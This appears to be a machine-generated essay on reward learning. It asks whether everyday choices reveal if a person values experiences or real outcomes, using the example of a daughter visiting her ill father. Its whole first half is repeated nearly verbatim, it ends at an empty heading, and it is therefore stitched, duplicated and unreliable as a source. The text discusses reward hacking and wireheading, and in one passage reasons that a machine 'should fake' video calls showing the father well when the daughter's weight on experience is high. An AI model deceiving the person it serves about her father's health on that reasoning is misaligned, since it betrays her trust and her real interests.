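# Why everyday choices cannot show whether people want experiences or real outcomes

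## Two hypotheses about what a person wants, and how machines infer wants from behaviour

Reward learning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for inferring what a person wants from what that person does. Suppose a machine has a record of a woman driving an hour every Sunday to see her elderly father. The visits presumably have something to do with his being well. She may want him to be well, or she may want the experience of knowing that he is well, such as the relief when he opens the door and the easy mind on the drive home. Either want would lead her to make the same visits.

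A *reward function* gives each situation a number for how much the person values it. An *experience-based* reward function depends only on what the person feels, perceives or believes. If two situations look and feel the same to the daughter, it gives them the same number, even if her father is healthy in one and dying in the other. An *outcome-based* reward function depends on how the world actually is, whether or not she finds out.

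This distinction is not the same as the one between selfishness and kindness. A man who wants to play the piano well, rather than just feel that he does, has an outcome-based want about himself. A daughter who cared only about her own peace of mind would still look after her father, because keeping him healthy is, for now, the most reliable way for her to get good news about him.

She may also want both. Let O be 1 if the father is well and 0 if he is not, and let E be 1 if the daughter believes he is well and 0 if she does not. The mixed hypothesis gives experience a weight w between 0 and 1:

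R = w·E + (1 − w)·O

With w = 1 the reward is purely experience-based, and with w = 0 it is purely outcome-based. Probably few people have a w of exactly 0 or 1. But in any week when her belief is correct, E equals O and R is the same for every w, so her choices that week cannot show which w she has.

*The Pointers Problem* clearly states the outcome-based view. Its author wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy, and would prefer that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well somewhere, even if no news ever comes. The essay also raises a problem for this view, which is that people value things as they conceive of them, and some of those things may not exist. Someone who cares whether ghosts are happy, for example, has an outcome-based want that corresponds to no real outcome. This is less of a problem for a father's health, but the facts that count are still the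 ones that fit the daughter's idea of being well, and a machine would have to find those facts in its own, perhaps very different, model of the world.

### From choices to a reward function

Reward learning starts from a description of the person's surroundings. The description lists the *states*, or situations that can arise (father ill and daughter at home, father ill and daughter with him, and so on), the *actions* open to the person, and the probability of each state following each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a known reward function and searches for the *policy*, or rule for acting, that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works in reverse, inferring the reward function from the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward function made a policy optimal, given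 the policy and a known environment. Ng and Russell's earlier paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

To run the search, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The simplest model has them choose perfectly. Each choice then becomes a constraint: whatever the daughter did must have had at least as much reward as anything else she could have done. This is brittle. One Sunday when she cannot face the traffic, and no reward function that strictly favours visiting fits the record any more. Most methods therefore assume noisy choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain. The standard version is the *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of choosing option c is

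P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Say a visit is worth 2 and a Sunday at home is worth 1. With β = 1 the daughter visits on about 73% of Sundays, and with β = 3 on about 95%. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows without limit the model turns back into perfect choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the formula: it is the least committal distribution (in the technical sense of maximum entropy) for someone who settles, on average, for a reward within some margin of the best.

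Noise in a person's choices helps the learner. If someone always chooses the best option, their choices reveal only a ranking, but if they sometimes choose a worse one, the frequencies also show how large the gaps are. If the daughter visits 73% of the time and β is 1, a visit must be worth one unit more to her than staying home. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for comparisons, and warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The frequency also shows only the size of the gap, not whether the extra unit consists of her father's health or her own peace of mind.

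Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. They suppose that a worker choosing between jobs always takes the better one, but that each job's value to the worker shifts from day to day because of private shocks the researcher can't see. Machine learning researchers suppose instead that the person gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield identical choice probabilities when their scales match. They therefore predict choices equally well, and a researcher can't tell from any log of choices which is true.

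Real people fit none of these models very well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if a model fails to explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), learned reward functions in practice absorb people's biases, beliefs and temporary bodily states along with their preferences. Absorbing beliefs is a problem here because the question is whether the daughter values her belief about her father or only acts on it.

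Besides behaviour, the other main source of data is people's judgements. In learning from comparisons, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour, often a robot's or a program's, and picks the better one. In learning from ratings, the person approves or disapproves of a single stretch. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons and ratings all as choices from different sets of options. Someone demonstrating a task chooses from everything they could have done, and someone comparing two clips chooses from two. Someone who disapproves of what a robot did is treated as preferring what they had expected it to do. It also matters here that people who judge respond to what they have been shown, whereas people who act usually live with the result.

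Developers train today's language models on both demonstrations and comparisons. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), they usually have a model imitate the demonstrations directly and learn a reward only from the comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues instead inferred an explicit reward from the demonstrations by training a small classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own. They used 4,000 demonstrations, which a stronger model wrote for adult and child readers. Excluding ties, a three-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone beat the original model 79% of the time. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to about 86%.

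Inferring wants from comparisons brings another problem, because a machine can mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is only looking after her health, she would be happier with a healthier ice cream. The usual method assumes that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the reward within each one, but people also consider what could follow each clip. The paper proves that when each clip is a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the learner mistakes the *value* of each state (the reward a person expects from there on, relative to the long-run average) for its reward. In the paper's three-state example, the resulting machine stays forever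 in a penalized intermediate state instead of continuing to the goal, and no policy does worse.

A learner could make the same mistake about the daughter. If she phones on Wednesdays to ask whether her father needs anything, she may want the answer only so that she can act on it. A learner that confuses means with ends would infer that she wants the answer for its own sake, and so would favour the experience-based reading without evidence.

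### What the data can single out

A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Suppose the father lives beside a lake, and the learner cannot tell whether the daughter comes for him or for the water. Her ordinary Sunday visits fit both hypotheses. If he then spends some weeks in a city hospital and she drives there instead, that is evidence against the lake hypothesis. Enough such weeks would settle the question.

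Some differences between reward functions are harmless because they never affect behaviour. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what a perfect chooser does in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, on a different scale. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They use *experimental* unidentifiability for cases where two reward functions both explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The experience-based and outcome-based hypotheses differ in this second way.

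The right experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can impose any rules on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover everything recoverable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for noisy choosers: behaviour in sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant. Both results depend on being able to vary the environment. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze overnight, but nobody can rearrange a daughter's life, with her knowledge, so that her father's health and her news of it vary independently. She would need to know about the change for her choices to show which of the two she cares about.

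According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless whenever every reward function that fits the data would serve equally well for the intended use. Either hypothesis would do for a machine that only had to predict next Sunday's drive, but the choice between them may matter for one that acts on her behalf in new circumstances.

A *prior* is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. In the lake example, suppose she is 19 times as likely to drive to the hospital if she comes for her father as if she comes for the water. After seeing that drive, a learner that began at 50% for the father moves to 95%, while one that began at 10% moves to about 68%. More weeks of the same evidence would bring the two together. When both hypotheses make a choice equally likely, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1, and each learner stays at its prior however many such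 choices it sees.

Many learners have no explicit prior, yet they still finish training with one reward function rather than another. *Inductive bias* is whatever in a learning method makes it select one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Suppose the record of each Sunday includes a photograph of the daughter's face and her father's medical notes, and that she smiles exactly when the notes are good. A neural network that learns to detect smiles more easily than diagnoses will probably base its reward function on the smile. Designers can also add a bias deliberately. Wiliński and colleagues limit their reward to eight properties of an answer, including its length and another model's score for its helpfulness. This makes the reward easy to inspect, but it also prevents the reward from depending on whether the advice worked. Skalse and colleagues note that if a machine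 learns in one environment and acts in another with very different reachable states, the reward it has learned will depend mostly on inductive bias.

### When a machine can supply the experience directly

*Wireheading* means producing a reward signal or a pleasant experience directly, without the thing it normally indicates. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward function, and limits the term to tampering with the measurement itself. The paper's example of reward hacking in general is a robot gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. I think this is a borderline case under any reading of the definition, since the gripper left the camera alone and changed only what was in its view.

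## Two hypotheses about what a person wants, and how machines infer wants from behaviour

Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods for inferring what a person wants from what that person does. Suppose a machine has a record of a woman's Sundays, and every Sunday she drives an hour to see her elderly father. Her visits presumably have something to do with his being well. She may want him to be well, or she may want the experience of knowing that he is well, with the relief when he opens the door and the peace of mind on the drive home. Either want would lead her to make the same visits.

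A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation a number for how much the person values it. An *experience-based* reward function depends only on what the person feels, perceives or believes. It gives two situations the same number if they look and feel the same to the daughter, even if her father is healthy in one and dying in the other. An *outcome-based* reward function depends on how the world actually is, whether or not she ever finds out.

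This distinction is separate from the one between selfishness and kindness. A man who wants to play the piano well, rather than to feel that he does, has an outcome-based want about himself. A daughter who cared only about her own peace of mind would still look after her father, because keeping him healthy is, for now, the most reliable way to get good news about him.

She may also want both. Let O be 1 if the father is well and 0 if he is not, and let E be 1 if the daughter believes he is well and 0 if she does not. The mixed hypothesis gives experience a weight w between 0 and 1:

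R = w·E + (1 − w)·O

The reward depends only on experience when w = 1 and only on outcomes when w = 0. Probably few people are exactly at either end. But in any week when her belief is correct, E equals O and R is the same for every w, so her choices that week can't show which w she has.

The essay *The Pointers Problem* clearly states the outcome-based view. Its author wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy from the outside, and might prefer that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well somewhere, even if no news ever comes. The essay also raises a difficulty for this view, which is that people value things as they conceive of them, and some of those things may not exist. Someone who cares whether ghosts are happy has an outcome-based want that may correspond to nothing real. A father's health is a less difficult case, but the facts that count are still the ones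 that fit his daughter's idea of being well, and a machine would have to locate those facts in its own, perhaps very different, picture of the world.

### From choices to a reward function

Reward learning starts by describing the person's surroundings with a set of *states*, or situations that can arise (father ill and daughter at home, father ill and daughter with him, and so on), a set of *actions* open to the person, and the probabilities of which state follows which action. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a known reward function and searches for the *policy*, or rule for acting, that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the policy and tries to infer the reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask which reward function made a policy optimal in a known environment.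 Ng and Russell's earlier paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

To run the search, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The simplest model has them choose perfectly. Each choice then becomes a constraint: whatever the daughter did must have had at least as much reward as anything else she could have done. This is brittle. One Sunday when she cannot face the traffic, and no reward function that strictly favours visiting fits the record any more. Many methods therefore assume noisy choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain. The standard version is the *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of choosing option c is

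P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Say a visit is worth 2 and a Sunday at home is worth 1. With β = 1 the daughter visits on about 73% of Sundays, and with β = 3 on about 95%. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows without limit the model turns back into perfect choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the formula: it is the least committal distribution (in the technical sense of maximum entropy) for someone who settles, on average, for a reward within some margin of the best.

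Noise in a person's choices helps the learner. Perfect choices show only how the person ranks the options, but the frequencies of noisy choices also show how large the gaps in value are. If the daughter visits 73% of the time and β is 1, a visit must be worth one unit more to her than staying home. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for comparisons, and warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Even then, the frequency shows only the size of the gap, not whether the extra unit consists of her father's health or her own peace of mind.

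Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. They suppose that a worker choosing between jobs always takes the better one, but that each job's value to the worker shifts from day to day because of private shocks the researcher cannot see. Machine learning researchers suppose instead that the person gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield identical choice probabilities when their scales match, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone which account is true.

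Real people fit none of these models very well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model fails to explain behaviour even when researchers know the reward, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), learned reward functions in practice capture people's biases, temporary bodily states and beliefs as well as their preferences. Capturing beliefs is a problem here because the question is whether the daughter values her belief about her father or only acts on it.

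Besides people's behaviour, the main source of data is their judgements. In learning from comparisons, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour, often a robot's or a program's, and picks the better one. In learning from ratings, the person approves or disapproves of a single stretch. Jeon and colleagues treat judgements and behaviour alike as choices from different sets of options. Someone demonstrating a task chooses from everything they could have done, and someone comparing two clips chooses from two. Disapproving of what a robot did counts as preferring what one had expected it to do. People who act usually live with the result, however, while people who judge respond to whatever is on the screen.

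Developers train today's language models on both demonstrations and comparisons. They usually have a model imitate the demonstrations directly and learn a reward only from the comparisons, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). Wiliński and colleagues instead infer an explicit reward from the demonstrations by training a small classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own. They used 4,000 demonstrations that a stronger model wrote for adult and child readers. Another model then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original three-billion-parameter model. Excluding ties, the model trained by imitation alone won 79% of the time, and the model trained by imitation and then on the inferred reward won about 86%.

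Machines that learn what people want from comparisons can mistake means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she likes ice cream and chose vegetables only for her health, it should find her a healthier ice cream. The usual method assumes that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the reward within each one, but people also consider what could follow each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are single steps and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the *value* of each state (the reward a person expects from there on, relative to the long-run average) and treats it as the reward. In their three-state example, the resulting machine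 stays permanently in an undesirable state on the way to the goal, and no policy does worse.

A learner that confuses means with ends could misread the daughter too. If she phones on Wednesdays to ask whether her father needs anything, she may want the answer only so that she can act on it. The learner could conclude that she wants the answer for its own sake, and so lean towards the experience-based reading without any evidence for it.

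### What the data can single out

A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Suppose the father lives beside a lake, and the learner cannot tell whether the daughter comes to see him or the lake. Her ordinary Sunday visits fit both hypotheses. If he spends some weeks in a city hospital and she visits him there, that is evidence against the lake hypothesis, and enough such weeks would settle the question.

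Some differences between reward functions can never be settled by observing behaviour, and some of those are harmless. Amin and Singh point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what a perfect chooser does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, on a different scale. They call this *representational* unidentifiability. They call it *experimental* unidentifiability when two reward functions both explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The difference between experience-based and outcome-based reward is of this second kind.

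Experimental unidentifiability can be resolved if the learner is free to experiment. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can impose any rules it likes on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover everything recoverable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show similarly that a noisy chooser's behaviour in sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but nobody can rearrange a daughter's life, with her knowledge, so that her father's health and her news of it vary independently. She would need to know about the arrangement for her choices to show which of the two she cares about.

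Skalse and colleagues count this ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data would serve equally well for the intended use. A machine could adopt either hypothesis if it only had to predict next Sunday's drive, but the choice between them may matter if it acts on her behalf in new circumstances.

When the data don't settle which hypothesis is right, a learner's conclusion depends on its *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. In the lake example, the drive to the hospital might be 19 times as likely if she comes for her father as if she comes for the water. A learner that began at 50% for the father would then move to 95%, while one that began at 10% would reach only about 68%. More weeks of the same behaviour would bring the two together. But when both hypotheses make a choice equally likely, each learner keeps its starting probabilities,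 however many such choices it sees.

Many learners have no explicit prior but still end training with one reward function rather than another. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Suppose the record of each Sunday includes a photograph of the daughter's face and her father's medical notes, and that she smiles exactly when the notes are good. A neural network that learns to recognise smiles more easily than diagnoses will probably base its reward function on the smile.

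Designers can also add a bias on purpose. Wiliński and colleagues limit their reward to eight properties of an answer, including its length and another model's score for its helpfulness. This makes the reward easy to inspect, but it also prevents the reward from depending on whether the advice worked. Skalse and colleagues note that if a machine learns in one environment and acts in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on inductive bias.

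### When a machine can supply the experience directly

*Wireheading* means producing a reward signal or a pleasant experience directly, without the thing it normally indicates. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits the term to tampering with the measurement itself and treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in a reward function. The paper's example of reward hacking is a robot gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This is close to wireheading, but the gripper changed only what the camera could see and did not tamper with the camera.

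Some reward functions make wireheading the best plan. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) splits each state into the actual situation and a delusion that can alter the agent's reward signal. A chess program that assigns 1 to positions it has really won gains nothing from a delusion. A program that assigns to each state whatever the signal reads, delusion included, does best by fixing the signal at 1, even if it never wins a game. The two programs correspond to the two hypotheses about the daughter, except that in her case the machine would be arranging the delusion for a person rather than for itself.

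Suppose her father falls ill, and a machine working for her has a week to do one of two things. It can find him a doctor, who will cure him with probability 0.7, and she will learn the true result. Or it can leave him ill and produce flawless video calls in which he looks fine. The doctor is worth 0.7 on both hypotheses, but the calls are worth 1 on the experience-based hypothesis and 0 on the outcome-based one. Under the mixture the calls are worth w, so the machine should fake them if w is above 0.7 and find the doctor if it is below, but it cannot learn anything about w from her ordinary Sundays, even after years of them.

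Calls of this kind already exist. CGTN (2026) described a mother in Shandong, in eastern China, who answered a video call every day from an AI replica of her only son and asked whether he was eating properly. The son had died more than a year earlier, and his family had hired an AI company to build the replica. NDTV reported that the mother was in her eighties and had heart disease. Feng (2024), in *Chinese companies offer to resurrect dead loved ones. It raises questions*, reported an earlier case in which a grandson used a video avatar to hide his uncle's death from his grandmother, then told her the truth once her health had improved. He did not regret the lie, though he did not think a clone was the same as the person.

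If the Shandong mother wanted the experience of a living son, the calls gave her most of it. If she wanted only that her son be alive, the calls made no difference, because he was already dead. But they went against her wants if she also wanted other things to be true, such as that she had mourned him or that her family did not lie to her. Most people probably do have wants like these, in which case an outcome-based machine should refuse to make the calls.

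Her family may have been thinking more about her heart than her wishes. Whether an illusion is good for someone is a separate question from whether they want it. Reward learning addresses what people want, which fits the preference-based approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes as dominant in the field.

Her obvious enjoyment of the calls does not show what she wanted, because she believed they were real and would have enjoyed them under either hypothesis. She also never had to choose knowingly between a pleasant illusion and the truth, as the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to do in his experience machine thought experiment.

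## An ordinary week: why everyday choices fit both hypotheses

The daughter has never had to choose between a pleasant illusion and the truth either. In an ordinary week, she chooses whether to drive to her father's house or stay home. That choice can reveal little about what she wants, as a few invented numbers show.

Suppose her father ends the week well with probability 0.9 if she visits, because she brings his pills and makes sure he takes them, and with probability 0.5 if she stays at home. The drive costs her 0.2. On the outcome-based hypothesis his being well is worth 1 to her, and on the experience-based hypothesis her believing it is worth 1. The week can end in four states:

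| How the week ends | Outcome-based reward | Experience-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| He is well and she believes he is well | 1 | 1 |
| He is ill and she believes he is ill | 0 | 0 |
| He is well but she believes he is ill | 1 | 0 |
| He is ill but she believes he is well | 0 | 1 |

The hypotheses differ only in the last two rows, and no week ends in either row if her belief always matches the facts. A visit is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on both hypotheses, and staying at home is worth 0.5. Under either hypothesis, a daughter who always chooses the higher-valued option will visit every Sunday, and one who chooses noisily, with β = 5, will visit on about 73% of Sundays.

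Now suppose she has a third option, which is free. A company offers to send her a report every week that her father is well, whatever his actual condition, and to make her forget that she agreed to this, since the reports wouldn't reassure her if she remembered. Her father would be well with probability 0.5, just as if she stayed at home, but she would be certain to believe he was well. The offer is worth 0.5 under the outcome-based reward, so she should keep visiting, and 1.0 under the experience-based reward, so she should sign up.

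If she wants both the experience and the real outcome, and puts weight w on the experience, the false reassurance is worth 0.5 + 0.5w. That is more than the visit's 0.7 when w is above 0.4. So if she turned the company down, she might still be putting more than a third of the weight on her own peace of mind.

A result by Amin and Singh guarantees that some test of this kind exists. They rescale every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and prove that two reward functions lead a perfect chooser to the same behaviour in every possible environment only if the rescaled versions are identical. The two columns of the table already run from 0 to 1, and they differ, so in some environment they would lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental" because an experiment can remove it. They make one exception for indifference, which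 no experiment can rule out. Someone who values every state equally has no reason to prefer any action, so indifference fits whatever a perfect chooser does.

### When the news is sometimes wrong

News of an elderly parent is rarely perfect. Suppose the reports that reach the daughter are right 95% of the time, and that she believes them. If she visits, the probability that she ends the week believing her father is well is

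0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

and if she stays at home it is 0.50. Now about one week in twenty does end in one of the bottom two rows of the table, and it may look as though a patient observer could use those weeks to tell the hypotheses apart. On the experience-based hypothesis, a visit is worth 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66, which is only 0.16 better than staying at home. With β = 5 she would visit on 69% of Sundays and not 73%.

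But this assumes that the observer already knows how much she values peace of mind compared with an hour's drive. If peace of mind is worth 1/0.9 (about 1.11) rather than 1, a visit improves her expected experience by 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. The visit adds the same amount on the outcome-based hypothesis, so the figure is 73% again. Any mixed reward a·E + b·O fits her choices equally well as long as 0.9a + b = 1.

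The general condition is a straight line. Write o for the probability that her father is well after a given action, and e for the probability that she believes he is. The gap remains whenever, across all the actions open to her,

e = m·o + c, with m greater than 0.

Multiplying the weight on experience by 1/m turns e into o + c/m. The c/m term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect her choices. In her case m is 0.9 and c is 0.05, which gives the line e = 0.9o + 0.05. False reassurance is far off this line. At o = 0.5 the line gives e = 0.5, but the company's reports give e = 1.

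With only two actions the condition is easy to meet, because any two points lie on a line and the line only has to slope upward. A third action could fall slightly off that line. Suppose her information is 99% reliable when she visits, 90% when she phones and 80% when she does neither, and that phoning costs 0.05 and leaves her father well with probability 0.6. The line through the other two actions gives e = 0.598 for phoning, but the true value is 0.58. With β = 5, she would choose phoning over doing nothing 56% of the time on the outcome-based hypothesis and 54% on the experience-based one. An observer would need roughly 1,900 choices between the two to tell those percentages apart with reasonable confidence, or 36 years at one a week. A mild dislike of phoning, worth about 0.02, would produce the same difference.

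*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty by how sharply a noisy chooser's behaviour responds when the reward function changes in a particular direction. A learner needs more demonstrations when the response is weaker, and no number is enough when there is no response. If the daughter's reward function shifts weight from her father's health to her belief about it, at the exchange rate above, her behaviour doesn't change at all in the two-action week and changes very little once she can phone.

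*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for machines taught by examples and other feedback. How much a machine can learn about the reward depends on how the feasible paths differ in the features that matter. The paper compares two grid mazes with the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. A reward learned in the first maze works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first, even after unlimited feedback. The daughter's ordinary weeks are like the second maze, because any action that is better for her father is also better, in fixed proportion, for her peace of mind.

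### Only what she foresees counts as evidence

People choose by what they expect to happen. Suppose the daughter is too busy for a month to make the drive, and pays a carer 0.2 a week to visit her father in her place. She expects the carer to do as much good as she would, but the carer never goes and instead sends her some cheerful old photographs. Her father is well with probability 0.5 and she is certain that he is fine, so the true result is the same as with the company's false reassurance. Her decision to pay still isn't evidence about what she wants, because she thought she was buying a visit, which is worth 0.7 on both hypotheses.

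A learner that knew about the fraud, and assumed that she knew too, would badly misjudge what she wants. It would calculate that paying the carer is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on the outcome-based hypothesis and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on the experience-based one, against 0.5 for doing nothing. With β = 5, her chance of paying each week would be 27% on the first hypothesis and 82% on the second. After four payments, the learner would put the odds at about 85 to 1 that she wants only the photographs.

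Economists call the assumption behind this mistake *rational expectations*: that people's beliefs about what their actions will bring about match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a strong assumption that researchers make in order to identify rewards. Sometimes researchers can work the other way round. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players which took it as given that a server wants to win the game, and inferred from the direction of the serves what each player believed about their chances. Nobody can take the daughter's wants as given, since they are the thing in dispute. (If a learner must also work out how irrational she is, that adds an ambiguity of its own.)

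Ordinary uncertainty doesn't count as foreseen divergence either, at least for a careful reasoner. Suppose her peace of mind is proportional to her confidence that her father is well, and that she knows her reports are right 95% of the time. After a visit she gets good news with probability 0.86, which leaves her 99.4% confident, and bad news with probability 0.14, which leaves her 32% confident. Her average confidence is 90%, which is also the true probability that he is well. Under Bayes' rule, the confidence a person expects to have after hearing the news equals the confidence they have beforehand, however reliable the reports are. So for her the straight line has m = 1 and c = 0 every week, even if the reliability of her news keeps changing.

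Her choice can distinguish between the two hypotheses only if she expects to hold a belief later that she would now reject, or expects never to experience the result. If she accepted the company's offer, she would later hold such a belief because she would forget having made the arrangement. She would never experience the result if it came after her death.

### What unlimited data leave undetermined

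The argument so far has used one family and a few numbers, but the theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover any environment with finitely many states and actions. They describe exactly which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged. Two of these changes need explaining.

*Potential shaping* adds a bonus to the reward when someone enters a state and subtracts it when they leave. For example, a reward function could add 5 whenever the daughter parks outside her father's house and subtract 5 whenever she drives off. With an adjustment for discounting (the lower weight people give to later rewards), the additions and subtractions cancel over any journey, so her choices stay the same.

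*Redistribution* raises the reward for some results of an action and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, adding a prize of a million for heads and a fine of a million for tails doesn't change the average reward for tossing a fair coin.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a noisy chooser | Redistribution, potential shaping, and all rewards on steps that can never be reached |
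| Behaviour of a perfect chooser | All of these, and any other change that keeps the same actions best in the states the person visits |
| Noisy comparisons of any two possible clips | Only rewards on steps that are impossible |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same bonus in every starting state, and rewards on steps that can never be reached |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole histories | The same, plus the overall scale, and in some environments more |

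The daughter's two hypotheses differ by a redistribution, which changes the reward for individual weeks but not its average after each choice. If the reports are right 95% of the time, replacing the outcome-based reward O with (E − 0.05)/0.9 leaves the average at 0.9 after a visit and 0.5 after a week at home. If the reports are always right, the two hypotheses differ only on weeks that never occur, and the data don't constrain the reward for those weeks.

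Comparisons of short clips look more promising, since redistribution is missing from that row of the table. If the reports are sometimes wrong, the father could be well in a week when the daughter fears the worst, and ill in a week when she suspects nothing. She could look back on one week of each kind and say which was better. Picking the first would count in favour of the outcome-based hypothesis. She would have to know both the facts and what she had believed at the time, and judging from partial information raises a separate problem. Under perfect tracking neither week is possible, so she could not make this comparison.

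Adding more kinds of data from the same environment may not help much. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources rules out more possibilities than either does alone if each rules out something the other does not. But they also find that most sources leave similar possibilities open while the environment stays fixed.

These ambiguities do no harm while the environment and the discount rate stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner with the right model of noisy choice and unlimited data infers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, in the environment where it learned. This guarantee fails if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change at all, even in one state. They prove that some reward functions compatible with the data are then as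 far apart as their measure of distance allows. The same happens if the discount rate changes, in any environment where actions make a difference.

A tiny change can do so much damage because it stops large rewards and penalties from cancelling. If the coin comes up heads 51% of the time, the prize and fine that used to cancel are worth 20,000 a toss. A similar reward function for the daughter has a = 111.1 and b = −99, which satisfies 0.9a + b = 1. It describes a woman who strongly wants to believe that her father is well and wants almost as strongly for him to be ill. It fits every ordinary Sunday perfectly, but if the reliability of her reports fell from 95% to 94%, it would predict that she stops visiting, because staying at home would be better by 0.69.

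Few people would take that hypothesis seriously. Under the two reasonable hypotheses, the same drop in reliability hardly matters. A visit is still better than staying at home, by 0.2 on the outcome-based hypothesis and 0.19 on the experience-based one. The two predict different choices only when the link between fact and belief changes a great deal, as it does with false reassurance. The theorem about small changes is correct, but it matters mostly for reward functions that a sensible prior would rule out. A prior can't settle the choice between experience and outcome in the same way, because people could plausibly want either.

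The theorem also depends on how researchers define rewards. Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on the state that the step leads to. They prove that such a reward function can fit the old environment perfectly and still give any values to the actions whose consequences have changed. If rewards may depend only on the current state and action, this redistribution is no longer possible. But the learner in the daughter's case still can't tell the two hypotheses apart, because they differ by potential shaping once the state in which Monday begins records how Sunday turned out.

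The restriction does help a learner that can watch the same person in several environments, which is the setting of Cao and colleagues' result. Villin and colleagues add a way of choosing among the environments. Their method observes the expert once in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. They have in mind a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but skilled demonstrators are expensive. The daughter, however, can easily get more demonstrations.

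### The same gap in economics and in predicting machines

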